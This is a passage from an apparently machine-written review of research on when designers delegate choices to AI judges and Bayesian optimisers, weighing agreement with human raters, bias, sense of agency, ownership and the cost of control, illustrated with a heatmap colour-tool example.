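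*AesCode* (2026) reports the same pattern for an automatic score of visual quality. People agreed with the score's ranking of two designs 94 per cent of the time when the scores were far apart, and 67 per cent when they were close. A tool that displayed the gap between two designs' scores would give its users some idea of how reliable its ranking was.

How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on the kind of question it is asked. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), an AI judge checked whether two images showed the same subject and whether a set of designs was consistent. Its agreement with two professional designers, measured by kappa, was about 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure is somewhat inflated because it covers only the cases where the designers agreed with each other. In *TO-Agents* (2026), by contrast,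 an AI judge rated the quality of mechanical parts. Its kappa with human raters was 0.12 to 0.16 on one set of designs and around zero on another, partly because it gave middling marks to parts that people thought poor.

Some studies use an AI judge without comparing its scores with designers' ratings. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning designs and gave them to six image generators. A single AI model then scored the generated designs and the award winners. It gave a generator called ArtArk a higher average than the winners, 79.6 against 78.3 on posters and 80.7 against 80.3 on other work. ArtArk's designs may be better, or the AI model may favour different qualities than the award juries did. We can't tell which without designers' ratings of the same images. The project's code is also in an online account named ArtArk-AI, which is another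 reason for an independent check.

The result also depends on how the criteria are weighted. The AI judge rated all six generators below the award winners on originality, which made up 30 per cent of the total score. Chen and colleagues calculate that the winners would outscore ArtArk on posters if originality counted for more than about 43 per cent. A user who lets such a judge pick a poster also lets someone else decide how much originality matters.

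Users who can't tell a page with a serious flaw from a clean one have the most reason to let the tool decide, because today's better models usually can. But these users also can't check whether the tool's choice is right.

The case for letting the tool decide is weaker when users can see the differences between designs but hesitate to choose. They hesitate most when two designs are about equally good, and AI judges and designers agree least on those pairs. Designers often disagree with each other on them too, so either choice is likely to be defensible, and the user loses little by choosing alone.

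None of these comparisons tested whether an AI judge can predict what a particular audience needs. An analyst who is unsure what the forty district managers need would probably learn more by showing five of them two versions of the heatmap than by asking an AI judge.

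## Worry about one's own biases

E2, an expert on colour maps, wanted Cieran to decide more because of a worry about bias, not about a lack of skill in judging colours. Suppose an analyst makes heatmaps for forty district managers, who read most of them faster in several hues. If the analyst trained in a field that uses only one hue and always picks a single-hued map, the choices will be consistent but usually wrong for the managers.

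Besides habit, designers can be misled by anchoring, which means relying too heavily on whatever came first, such as a spreadsheet's default colours. They can also fall into design fixation, staying close to early ideas and leaving better alternatives untried, or mistake their own taste for their audience's. *Interaction Design With Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Liao, Dudley and colleagues, 2023) warns that when designers decide by hand what to test next, their biases and preferences can shape the whole search without their noticing.

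### When people think an algorithm is impartial

Software has no training in a particular field and no attachment to its first sketch, so it looks like a remedy for a designer's biases. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) found that people think AI can be more impartial than humans, and that they value impartiality in dividing scarce resources, yet still prefer a human to do it. Believing that a machine is impartial is therefore not enough to make people want it to decide.

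People don't always think algorithms make decisions less biased. In *Artificial fairness?* (2021), a study of police decisions, participants thought a decision was about equally unbiased whether or not an algorithm was behind it, but they saw decisions with good outcomes as less biased. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring and bail. People approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured privileged groups, so they were judging what the algorithm did, not just the fact that an algorithm was used.

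None of these studies involved design, where it is harder to say what an unbiased choice would be. If people judge design tools by outcomes too, an analyst who likes the tool's heatmap will tend to think the tool is impartial, but the analyst may like the heatmap because the tool has the same bias as the analyst.

### How a Bayesian optimiser searches

Some software chooses designs using measurements rather than taste. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) tested whether such software helps novice designers. The novices designed a way to touch virtual reality objects that are out of arm's reach. The virtual hand matches the real one close to the body, but beyond a certain distance it reaches farther than the real one.

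Designers had to set four numbers: the distance at which the virtual hand starts to shoot ahead, how strongly it does so, when the controller vibrates to signal a target, and how hard it vibrates. They wanted to make reaching fast and to keep the hand from overshooting the target, but these goals can conflict. A design is Pareto optimal if it can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on the other, and there are usually several such designs.

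Ten settings for each number would give 10,000 designs, and Chan and colleagues measured each design with 36 reaches. Nobody could test them all. Bayesian optimisation suits this kind of problem because, as *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) explains, it needs fewer tests on people than other methods do. It works as follows:

1. The person tests a few designs that the software picks at random. Chan and colleagues used ten.
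2. The software fits a surrogate model to the results. For every untested design, this model predicts the speed and accuracy and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Predictions are usually firm near designs that the person has tested and vague far away from them.
3. A formula called the acquisition function scores the untested designs by how much each is expected to improve on the best results so far.
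4. The person tests the design with the highest score, the software adds the result to its data, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The acquisition function in this experiment measured improvement as an area. Suppose speed and accuracy both run from 0 to 10. One of the two best designs so far scores 8 for speed and 3 for accuracy, and the other scores 4 for speed and 7 for accuracy. On a graph, each design covers a rectangle with one corner at zero and the opposite corner at the design's scores. The rectangles have areas of 24 and 28 and overlap by 12, so together they cover 40.

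The model predicts with certainty that one untested design would score 6 on both goals, which would raise the area by 6, to 46. It gives another untested design an even chance of scoring 8 and 7, which would raise the area by 16, to 56, or 2 and 2, which would add nothing. The expected gain is 6 for the safe design and 8 for the risky one, so the software proposes the risky one.

This calculation does not depend on who thought of a design or how long they have spent on it, so the method might help against fixation. But half the time, a person who tests the risky design will find it much worse than what they already had. This confused several of Chan's participants. Some thought the software was broken, and one wondered whether their own poor performance had caused the bad proposal. Ten of the twenty people who worked with the optimiser wanted some explanation of what it was doing.

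### Forty novices, with and without the optimiser

Chan and colleagues recruited 40 novice designers, mostly master's students, and randomly assigned half of them to work by hand. This group had up to an hour and used sliders to set the four numbers. They could try any design informally and ask for a formal measurement whenever they liked. The other half tested 40 designs that the optimiser chose, one after another. They had no sliders and could not skip a design. At the end, they picked three designs from the Pareto-optimal ones, of which there were 3.3 on average. Everyone then tested their own three final designs again.

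| Average per person | By hand | Led by the optimiser | Clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | No |
| Overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Overall workload | 57.6 | 49.6 | No |
| Expressiveness | 44.9 | 23.0 | Yes |

The optimiser group's designs were more accurate and about as fast. People in this group found the work less mentally demanding, but they reported a much weaker sense of agency and felt less ownership of the result. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their designs and confident in them.

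The accuracy result is weaker evidence for the optimiser than it looks. People in the optimiser group spent 78 minutes on the task and made 40 formal measurements, while those working by hand spent 52 minutes and made about 12. Because people in the optimiser group were also their own test users, and 40 measurements involve 1,440 reaches, practice alone may have reduced their overshoot in the final test. The other group practised too, however, with about 259 informal tries each.

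The two groups may also have traded off speed and accuracy differently. One person working by hand admitted focusing more on speed than accuracy. But neglecting one of two goals is a kind of bias, and the optimiser counters it by factoring both goals into every proposal.

The evidence that the optimiser widened the search is better. Chan and colleagues split the range of each of the four numbers in half, which divides the possible designs into 16 boxes. The optimiser group tested designs in about 1.5 times as many boxes as the people working by hand, who tried 271 designs on average. Part of this advantage is built into the method, because ten random designs would cover an average of between seven and eight boxes.

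Six of the people working by hand described some form of anchoring. Two said they had spent most of their time on fine-tuning. Another was unhappy with the design but didn't want to start again, because "that would be another long investment". People using the optimiser avoided this problem because they could never stay with a favourite.

The optimiser also kept people from using what they had learned. Six people in the optimiser group wanted to express their own ideas, especially when they disagreed with a proposal. One knew that the vibration should start closer to the target but had no way to ask for it. Another called it a waste of time to test a design that obviously wouldn't work. A third complained that the outcome "seemed not to reflect who I am", though someone worried about their own biases might prefer such an outcome.

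One group in the experiment had sliders but no suggestions, while the other had suggestions but no sliders. The experiment therefore can't show whether people in the second group lost their sense of agency because software was proposing the designs or because they could only test them.

In a study by Liao and colleagues, more experienced designers gained less from using an optimiser. Eight people, including four doctoral researchers and a professional designer, created sets of vibrations for a smartwatch, once in their own way and once with the optimiser. Each had two other people as test users. Users recognised 86 per cent of the vibrations made by hand and 88 per cent of those made with the optimiser, and both kinds of set had 6.13 different vibrations on average. These results show no sign of a large difference between the two methods, though a study of eight designers could easily miss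 a moderate one.

The optimiser reduced designers' workload from 62.7 to 45.2 on a 100-point scale. One designer trusted its results more than their own because the search had been so systematic. Others missed hearing test users' opinions of the designs, which might have given them ideas that accuracy measurements would not.

### Letting designers steer

Later systems give designers some control over the search. *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization* (2024) presents one that lets designers mark "forbidden regions", combinations of settings that the optimiser should not try. In a trial, people who used it explored more widely than people without an optimiser. Their designs were about as good as those from an optimiser that ran without a designer's input, and the users were much more engaged in the work.

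*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets designers steer an optimiser in words, for example by typing that they want to explore larger fonts. The optimiser then produces eight promising candidates, and a language model picks the one that best fits the request and gives a reason. The designer can test that candidate, change it with sliders or ask for another.

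Eighteen people with experience in interface design or software used this system on a mock web app. They also did similar tasks with sliders alone and with an optimiser they couldn't steer. Their sense of agency was clearly higher with the steerable system than with the optimiser alone, and about the same as with sliders. Twelve preferred the steerable system, three preferred the sliders, and three preferred the optimiser alone.

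But the optimiser alone found better designs than the steerable system. The steerable system's typical result was better than that of people using sliders, but the difference could have been due to chance. Niwa and colleagues suggest that steering lowers quality somewhat because the language model doesn't always pick the candidate that the optimiser rates highest.

The loss in people's sense of agency nearly disappeared in this experiment, but the text box may not be the reason, because the steerable system also gave people back their sliders. The loss in quality is uncertain too, because Niwa and colleagues saved time by replacing user tests with formulas that calculated how well each design would do. A designer's knowledge of real users would have helped only if the formulas reflected it.

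How people steer the tool also affects how much in charge they feel. In a second experiment, twelve other people compared typed requests with forbidden regions. Typing took less mental effort, and eight of the twelve preferred it, but forbidden regions gave people a stronger sense of agency. The quality of the designs did not clearly differ. People could see which designs they had ruled out with forbidden regions, but very exact typed requests often failed because the language model could choose only from the optimiser's eight candidates. One person thought the system had followed about half of what they asked for.

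Someone who fears their own biases has reason to be wary of steering the tool, since a designer who forbids dark backgrounds out of habit may rule out the best design. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi et al., 2024) offers some protection with a steerable optimiser, which was tested on battery design. Even if the user keeps steering it the wrong way, it eventually searches like an ordinary optimiser. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so a designer limited to forty tests may use them up before the effects of bad steering wear off.

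In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, the software instead predicts how the user will behave and plans accordingly. The software and the user each control one of two settings and choose together what to test. This planning made it easier to find the best design as long as the user didn't explore too much.

Another option is to limit when the designer can intervene. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which the software normally tests its top candidate without consulting an expert. When human input is needed, the software shows an expert a short list of candidates, and the expert can pick one or reject them all and suggest another. The expert's knowledge and biases can still influence the search, but at fewer points.

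### Which biases go away and which move

Delegating the search to an optimiser can remove the influence of early ideas, because nothing keeps the search near them, but the habits of whoever set it up can still shape the result. In Chan's experiment, the researchers chose the four numbers, their ranges and both goals. If an analyst sets an optimiser to search only single-hued colour maps, it will never find a better one with several hues. A habit may be harder to notice in the set-up than in a direct choice, because the search that follows is thorough.

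Testing can stop designers from mistaking their own taste for the audience's, but only if the audience does the testing. Chan's participants tested every design on themselves, so the optimiser fitted the designs to their own reach and reactions. Liao's designers had other people to test on, which is closer to normal practice. The analyst could likewise have the optimiser choose colour maps by how quickly a few managers find the worst five districts.

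A tool that learns a user's preferences also learns their biases, such as a habit of rating maps lower because they are green. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms trained on behaviour wrongly assume that people choose what they would want on reflection. Netflix users, for example, tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream the lowbrow ones that the service recommends. An algorithm that learns only from what they stream will infer that they want more lowbrow films.

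Defaults cause a similar error. People save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than out of their present income. An algorithm trained on either group would treat the effect of the scheme as a preference for saving a lot or a little. Similarly, a colour tool trained on charts from people who never changed the default colours would treat those colours as everyone's preference.

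People often can't explain their preferences, so asking users what they want is not enough. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining what people say with what they do, and looking closely at cases where the two differ. For example, an analyst might say that readability matters most but keep picking the prettier map.

A tool that has learned a person's bias can help that person see it. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their choices than in their own choices, even when the two were identical. They were also more likely to correct the bias when they thought it was the algorithm's. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this happened even when the researchers showed people their own ratings and falsely told them an algorithm had made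 them.

Those experiments concerned biases based on traits such as race, gender and age, which people readily recognise as unfair. A bias against green is less obvious, but Cieran's ranked list could still help E2 notice it. If every green map is near the bottom, E2 can ask whether there is a good reason for it. To do so, E2 has to inspect the list rather than let the tool decide.

A general AI model that hasn't learned from the user won't copy that user's habits, but it has biases of its own. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) notes that algorithms can detect and reduce human biases but can also continue or amplify them. Users may not notice when that happens. In the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), people relied on a system with a systematic bias much as they did on one that made random errors.

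A tool's bias can also spread to its users. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy, yet people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. A designer who uses a tool to avoid their own bias could therefore pick up the tool's bias and mistake it for their own judgement.

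The tool's first proposal can also become a new anchor. Chan's optimiser mostly avoids this by starting with ten random designs, none of which it presents as the answer. An image generator that returns one finished poster gives the user much more to get attached to. Correcting the poster also takes more effort than accepting it, and an experiment outside design suggests that such effort can lead people to let errors through. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check numbers that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong numbers. Paying people for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation.

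Some designers delegate because they think the tool is more objective than they are. If the same pattern holds in design, that belief also makes them worse at noticing the tool's mistakes. Beck's participants had a right answer to check against, which designers often lack.

Some remedies leave the decision with the designer. Hertwig and colleagues discuss blinding, which means deliberately keeping information from whoever makes a decision. A designer could choose between posters without knowing which they had made or which came first. This should reduce bias from attachment to their own work, as long as they don't recognise it, but it wouldn't affect a preference for certain colours.

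Software can also point out which of a person's judgements deserve a second look. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, asked 643 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some reviewed them one at a time, while others saw pairs of apartments that they had ranked in the opposite order to most people. Reviewing these pairs made their estimates more accurate and brought them closer to other people's, even when nobody told them why they were seeing the pairs. Direct advice from a machine had a larger effect, but software has to be trained on known prices to give it, whereas choosing the pairs requires only other people's comparisons.

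The analyst could use the same method by having a few managers compare heatmaps and then rechecking the pairs on which most of them disagreed. It matters a great deal who makes the comparisons, because if they come from other analysts trained in the same field, the software won't flag a habit that they all share.

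## The wish to adjust details and to feel the work is one's own

E1, P1 and P8 wanted to adjust single colours in the maps that Cieran made. People can want this for different reasons. An analyst might change the dark end of a tool's heatmap from red to brown because they know the health agency uses red only for emergencies, information the tool didn't have. Or they might want to make the choice themselves, even if red would work just as well. They might also want the chart to feel like their own work because it will go out under their name.

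Each of these reasons calls for a different tool. An analyst with a practical reason might be happy to type "no red" once and never use a slider. Someone who values deciding might be content to choose between two equally good maps. Neither option may be enough for an analyst who wants to feel ownership, if nothing in the finished chart came from them.

### Information the tool lacks

In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (Ataei, Matejka and colleagues, 2025), ten people with experience in engineering design worked on a gear train for a model wind turbine. A gear train is a set of gears and shafts that passes on rotation and changes its speed. Participants had to find the cheapest design that produced the right speed and put the output shaft in the right place. They used the same AI model through two interfaces, for ten minutes each.

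In Explore Mode, participants typed in the requirements and the software generated as many complete designs as they asked for. A simulator removed designs that couldn't work, and participants sorted the rest by cost or accuracy. In Copilot Mode, they built the gear train one part at a time. At each step the software listed possible parts and positions, ranked by the model's predicted probabilities, and the participant picked one.

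| | Explore Mode | Copilot Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 3 of 10 people | 1 of 10 people |
| Average confidence in the designs, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Found it easier to use | 7 | 3 |
| Learned more about gear trains from it | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Would choose it for daily work | 3 | 7 |

The halves come from people who gave a split answer. With ten participants, the differences in success and confidence could easily be due to chance. Still, for daily work, seven of them would choose the interface with which only one person had succeeded.

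Some participants had practical reasons. P3 pointed out that the model ignored stresses in the shafts and concluded, "I'm the person who has to think about all the other metrics." P1, who had designed gear trains for more than ten years, had no confidence that the designs could carry the necessary torque, because the software didn't show how much load each gear could take. P6 passed over top-ranked parts that seemed too expensive. P6 was also the only person who succeeded in Copilot Mode, after failing in Explore Mode.

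But people could also use their knowledge without choosing every part. In Explore Mode, P8 treated errors in position as minor because lengthening a shaft would fix them. Nobody got a workable design from their first batch in that mode, and most people responded by changing the requirements they had typed in. P3, for example, noticed that the designs kept overshooting in one direction and set a shorter target. In Copilot Mode, where people had more control over the parts, nobody changed the requirements, perhaps because building one or two gear trains took the whole ten minutes.

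Five participants said they felt more in control in Copilot Mode. P4 said it gave "the illusion of more control", then added, "I do still have that ability to select." That ability was real, because choosing a different gear at one step changes everything the software proposes afterwards. But someone who always takes the top-ranked option ends up with the same gear train the model would have built alone if set to pick the most likely part at each step. P9, who knew little about gears, decided to trust the AI and take the top pick. P2, the other experienced gear designer, sometimes did the same, and became frustrated when the software gave every position the same probability. The same interface therefore gave P6 a good deal of agency and P9 very little, although both selected the parts themselves.

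Direct control is also practical when a change is easier to show than to describe. An analyst can drag a colour until it looks right without naming it. In the experiment by Niwa and colleagues, by contrast, very exact typed requests often failed. For *Beyond Automation*, Khan, Shokrizadeh and Cheng (2025) interviewed 19 professional designers of apps and websites about using AI early in a project, when they are still looking for ideas. The designers wanted control over that search and tools they could work with visually.

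Unusually for such interviews, the designers interviewed showed little concern about copyright and ownership. This suggests that people can want control without worrying about who owns the result. It is weaker evidence about whether they want to feel the work is their own, because a designer who doesn't worry about copyright may still want that. There is also less to feel attached to at the start of a project than at the end.

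### What people pay to keep a decision

To find out whether people value deciding for its own sake, researchers have to rule out that people want to decide only because they expect to do better. Economists have done this in an experiment where people could bet money on themselves or on a partner (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014, *The Control Premium*). An earlier version of the paper (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) describes the design in detail.

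Participants looked at logic questions for 15 seconds each, some from a quiz they were about to take and some from their partner's quiz. They estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would get each one right, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. They learned only afterward that they would also make ten choices between two bets, each worth $20. One bet paid out if they answered a certain question correctly, and the other if their partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed their earlier estimates as they chose.

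Suppose a participant gives herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55 per cent. By her own estimates, the bet on herself is worth $10 on average and the bet on her partner $11. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up $1 on average. Overconfidence can't explain this choice, because any overconfidence is already included in the 50 per cent.

According to the published paper, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, given their estimates, but participants did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller in the main comparison of the 2012 version, at 56.3 against 59.9 per cent. In both versions, the average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of what the bets were expected to pay. In the 2012 data, this meant accepting a chance of winning 3 to 6 percentage points lower, or $0.62 to $1.19 on a $20 bet. The range reflects two ways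 of treating people whose choices didn't show exactly how much they would give up.

People varied widely around these averages. By the more cautious method, 45 of the 69 people whose choices were consistent with a fixed price for control would pay nothing for it. Eighteen would pay to bet on themselves, about $3 on average, and six would pay to avoid doing so. Price mattered to almost everyone, since participants nearly always took the better bet when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points. Most exceptions came when the chances were within 10 points of each other. Telling people more about their partner's ability did not clearly reduce the average price they would pay for control, so they were probably not just avoiding uncertainty about their partner.

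A control premium also affects the comparison between trust and self-confidence. An analyst who expects to pick the better colour map 72 per cent of the time, and expects the tool to do so 75 per cent of the time, would delegate if only accuracy mattered. With a control premium of 5 points, the analyst decides alone and gives up 3 points of expected accuracy. Owens and colleagues note that such a loss isn't clearly a loss of welfare, because the person may be getting something they value in return. That holds for a bet with one's own money, but when forty district managers have to read the chart, they are left with the worse map while only the analyst enjoys having decided.

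In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision, rather than betting on themselves. In their game, one player could keep the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, or hand that right to a second player. The first player named the minimum effort they would require from the second before handing it over. At that minimum, keeping the right and delegating it should be worth the same to the first player. The researchers then turned both options into lotteries with the same chances and payments but no decision attached, and had the first player price each one. On average, players valued the delegation lottery about 17 per cent more, which means they had demanded that much extra before giving up the decision.

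People might want to keep control of decisions because they enjoy power, dislike depending on others or want to rely on themselves. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, separated these motives in experiments in France and Japan, and in both countries only self-reliance had a clear effect. If self-reliance is the motive, replacing a human colleague with software shouldn't remove the reluctance to delegate. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, found that people delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human one, even when they knew that the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI, so distrust of machines can't fully explain their reluctance.

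Other experiments found much less reluctance. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes one in which people chose between lotteries, and most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected winnings. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to predict their choice from their earlier ones. Cieran works more like the second algorithm. In three experiments with 841 people, Schaap found little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. People weighed having a say in a decision against its benefits, and did so differently for financial and romantic choices.

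The participants in these experiments placed bets and did no design work. People who enjoy choosing colours may pay more to keep that decision than the bettors did to keep theirs, while people who find it tedious may pay to avoid it.

### How little adjustment is enough

People may accept a tool's work more readily if they can change it slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people predict how students ranked on a standardised test, from 1 (bottom) to 100 (top). Participants earned more for accurate predictions and could use their own or a statistical model's. They knew the model was off by 17.5 places on average.

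When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could move each prediction by up to 10 places, 76 per cent chose it, and when they could overrule it for 10 of the 20 students, 73 per cent did. A second experiment tested limits of 2, 5 and 10 places, and the size of the limit made little difference. People who could adjust the model also predicted more accurately, because fewer of them relied on their own predictions, which were worse.

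A limit of 2 places worked about as well as a limit of 10, which is hard to explain on practical grounds. Someone who knows that the model has placed a student 20 places too high gains little from being able to move the student by 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily more of it.

A tight limit also caps the harm from bad adjustments. If nobody can move a prediction by more than 2 places, the average error can't rise above 19.5. A colour tool could similarly let the analyst move each colour only a short distance in CIELAB, far enough to soften a harsh red but not far enough to make two districts look alike. But that limit wouldn't help the analyst whose agency reserves red for emergencies.

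Later work supports the effect, but its strength remains uncertain. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the experiment online and only partly reproduced the result. They also let some people influence how the model was built. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing which information it used did not. People who could both influence the model and adjust its predictions were no more willing to use it than people who could do only one.

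ArchUp's *Who Leads the Design?*, a review of research for architects, describes three experiments by Westphal and colleagues with nearly 480 people. Those who could modify a system's recommendations trusted it more, felt that they understood it better and were more inclined to follow it. This is useful when the system is accurate, but the ability to make changes could also make people more willing to accept its mistakes.

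### Ownership and effort

Control over the result is one of several sources of the feeling that a work is one's own, so someone can make every important decision about a poster and still feel that it isn't theirs. When *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (2025) asked 21 creative professionals about ownership, control was among the first things they brought up, along with the concept and how much the work embodied them.

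AI help tends to weaken people's feeling that the work is their own. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with AI coaching. People's sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale for the two texts they wrote with AI, though the writing took less mental effort. Some of the drop may come from the tasks, since everyone wrote the email without help and people may feel differently about emails and cover letters.

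*The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art* compared users' sense of ownership with the quality of their images. In the experiment, 300 people, mostly students, made digital art about cities and nature, each using one of three versions of a tool. Three judges with backgrounds in art and design then rated the results without knowing which version had produced them. All scores are out of 7.

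| | AI only offers suggestions | User writes prompts and revises AI images | AI makes the images and user picks one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of ownership | 4.41 | 4.86 | 3.88 |
| Sense of agency | 4.12 | 4.94 | 3.43 |
| Judges' rating of creativity | 4.12 | 4.96 | 4.41 |

The middle version scored best on every measure. In the other two versions, people who got only suggestions felt more ownership than people who picked from finished images, but the judges rated their work lower. The study did not test that difference in ratings, which is about two standard errors and so only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to treat a feeling of ownership as a sign of good work. Chan's optimiser likewise gave people more accurate designs that felt less like their own.

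It is unclear whether ownership comes from making choices or from putting in work. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) found that people felt more ownership when they wrote longer prompts, but longer prompts both take more effort and give the tool more direction. Adobe's *Why creative friction can lead to better outcomes* reports from interviews with creative professionals that ownership follows both effort and choices. Adobe sells design software, so its account needs some caution, and interviews can't separate the two causes. The distinction matters for tool design because, if effort alone produces the feeling, a tool could create it by giving people unnecessary work.

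When a person joins in also seems to matter. ArchUp describes two poetry experiments by McGuire and colleagues. Professional poets found the poems of people who edited a finished AI poem less creative than those of people who wrote alone, though better than the AI's unedited poems. The people who edited were also less confident in their own creativity. When people chose the concept, wrote the first line and then took turns with the AI, their poems were as good as those of people who wrote alone. An editing panel attached to a finished poster may therefore give users many controls, but too late for them to shape the idea.

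People can be responsible for a design that doesn't feel like their own. An analyst, for example, has to answer for a misleading heatmap even if the tool made it. The analyst therefore has good reason to want control over choices they might have to defend, such as where the scale begins, but not particularly over the exact shade of brown.

### What control costs

Each control that a tool offers gives users more to learn and think about. In the gear-train study, most people needed the full ten minutes of Copilot Mode to finish one or two designs, while Explore Mode produced about one design a second. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) point out that the effort of considering a decision may be enough to make people delegate it, whatever they think of their own ability. An analyst with a deadline may therefore let the tool choose the colours, even if they could choose them well themselves.

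Gong and Chen (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Creative Control in Designer-AI Co-Creation*, tried to weigh this cost against the benefit of ownership. They had 226 designers and design students each read one of two roughly 200-word descriptions of a designer using AI to design the look of a smart speaker. In one, the designer set the direction and the AI followed instructions. In the other, the AI led and the designer picked from its proposals and refined them. Participants then rated how much the work felt like theirs, how mentally demanding it was and how creative they had been.

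More control went with a stronger feeling of ownership, which went with higher ratings of creativity. It also went with more mental load, which went with lower ratings. The estimated effect through ownership was +0.16 and the effect through mental load was −0.07. The balance depended on experience:

| Design experience | Effect through ownership | Effect through mental load | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
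| About eight years | +0.24 | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Less than one year | +0.12 | −0.11 | +0.01 |

These estimates suggest that experienced designers benefit from control, while for beginners the benefits and drawbacks roughly cancel out. Gong and Chen recommend giving experienced designers more control and beginners more guidance.

The evidence is too weak to base a tool on. Participants in the experiment only imagined doing the design work they rated. Since there were no designs to judge, the experiment measured creativity by whether participants agreed with statements such as "I believe I demonstrated creativity in this task". Reading about hard decisions is also much less tiring than making them, which may have made control seem less demanding than it is. In the trial of Cieran, a real tool, both beginners asked for more control.

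Control can lower quality as well as take up time, as it seemed to when designers steered the optimiser in the study by Niwa and colleagues. People who keep control also may not use their own judgement. P2, for example, waited for the software to indicate which position was best.

### Telling useful control from the feeling of it

*The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested settings that were supposed to change what appeared in a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings acted at random.

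This could happen only because users can't easily tell from a feed whether a setting has worked. The analyst would notice at once if a slider that turns red into brown was broken, but with a slider labelled "readability" they can see only that the colours have changed, not whether managers will read them faster. Design tools have many controls of this kind, with names such as "balance", "creativity" or "professional". A dummy control is also unfair to users, who may blame themselves for a result they had no power to change.

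A study could separate useful control from the feeling of control by randomly assigning analysts to a heatmap tool with no slider, a working readability slider, or a slider that shifts the colours by a similar amount but at random. The analysts would rate their satisfaction, sense of agency and ownership, and district managers would then use the finished charts to find the five worst districts.

| Result | Likely explanation |
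|---|---|
| Managers are fastest with charts from the working slider | The control is useful |
| Both sliders please analysts equally, and managers are no faster with either | Analysts value the feeling of control |
| The working slider pleases analysts, but managers are slower than with no slider | Analysts are paying for control with their readers' time |

If the working slider does help, another group of analysts could show why. They would have no slider, but would type in what they know about the readers and the agency's rules before the software makes the map. If their maps are as good as those made with the slider, its practical value was in giving the software that information. If they still want the slider, they probably value deciding for themselves or feeling that the map is their own.

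The researchers could use the method of Owens and colleagues to measure, in money, how much analysts value making the decision themselves. Analysts would earn a bonus for each manager who found the right districts. Each analyst would first estimate how many managers would succeed with the analyst's own map and how many with the tool's, and then choose which map to send out. An analyst who expects 30 successes with their own map and 32 with the tool's, but sends out their own, gives up two expected bonuses and so values keeping their map at two bonuses or more.

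That price could still include ownership, because the analyst's own map is also the one they worked on. To test for the value of deciding alone, the researchers could let some analysts choose between two maps made by the software and have the software choose for others. Paying to make that choice would suggest that analysts value deciding, since neither map contains their work. To isolate ownership, the researchers could give analysts two equally readable maps, one they had adjusted and one a colleague had adjusted, and ask which they would rather publish under their own name.

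Researchers can use an existing tool's logs to measure how much users influence the result, without running a new experiment. For the gear-train study, they would rebuild each design with the top-ranked part at every step and compare it with what the participant made. If the two are the same, the participant approved the software's design without changing it, however much in control they felt. If they differ, engineers could judge which is better without knowing who chose the parts. *From Outcomes to Experience* argues that evaluations of AI for creative work should measure agency, ownership and well-calibrated trust as well as the output. A questionnaire can measure how much ownership people feel, but comparing their design with the software's is a better measure of how much agency they had.

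## How the wish to delegate changes with the task and the moment

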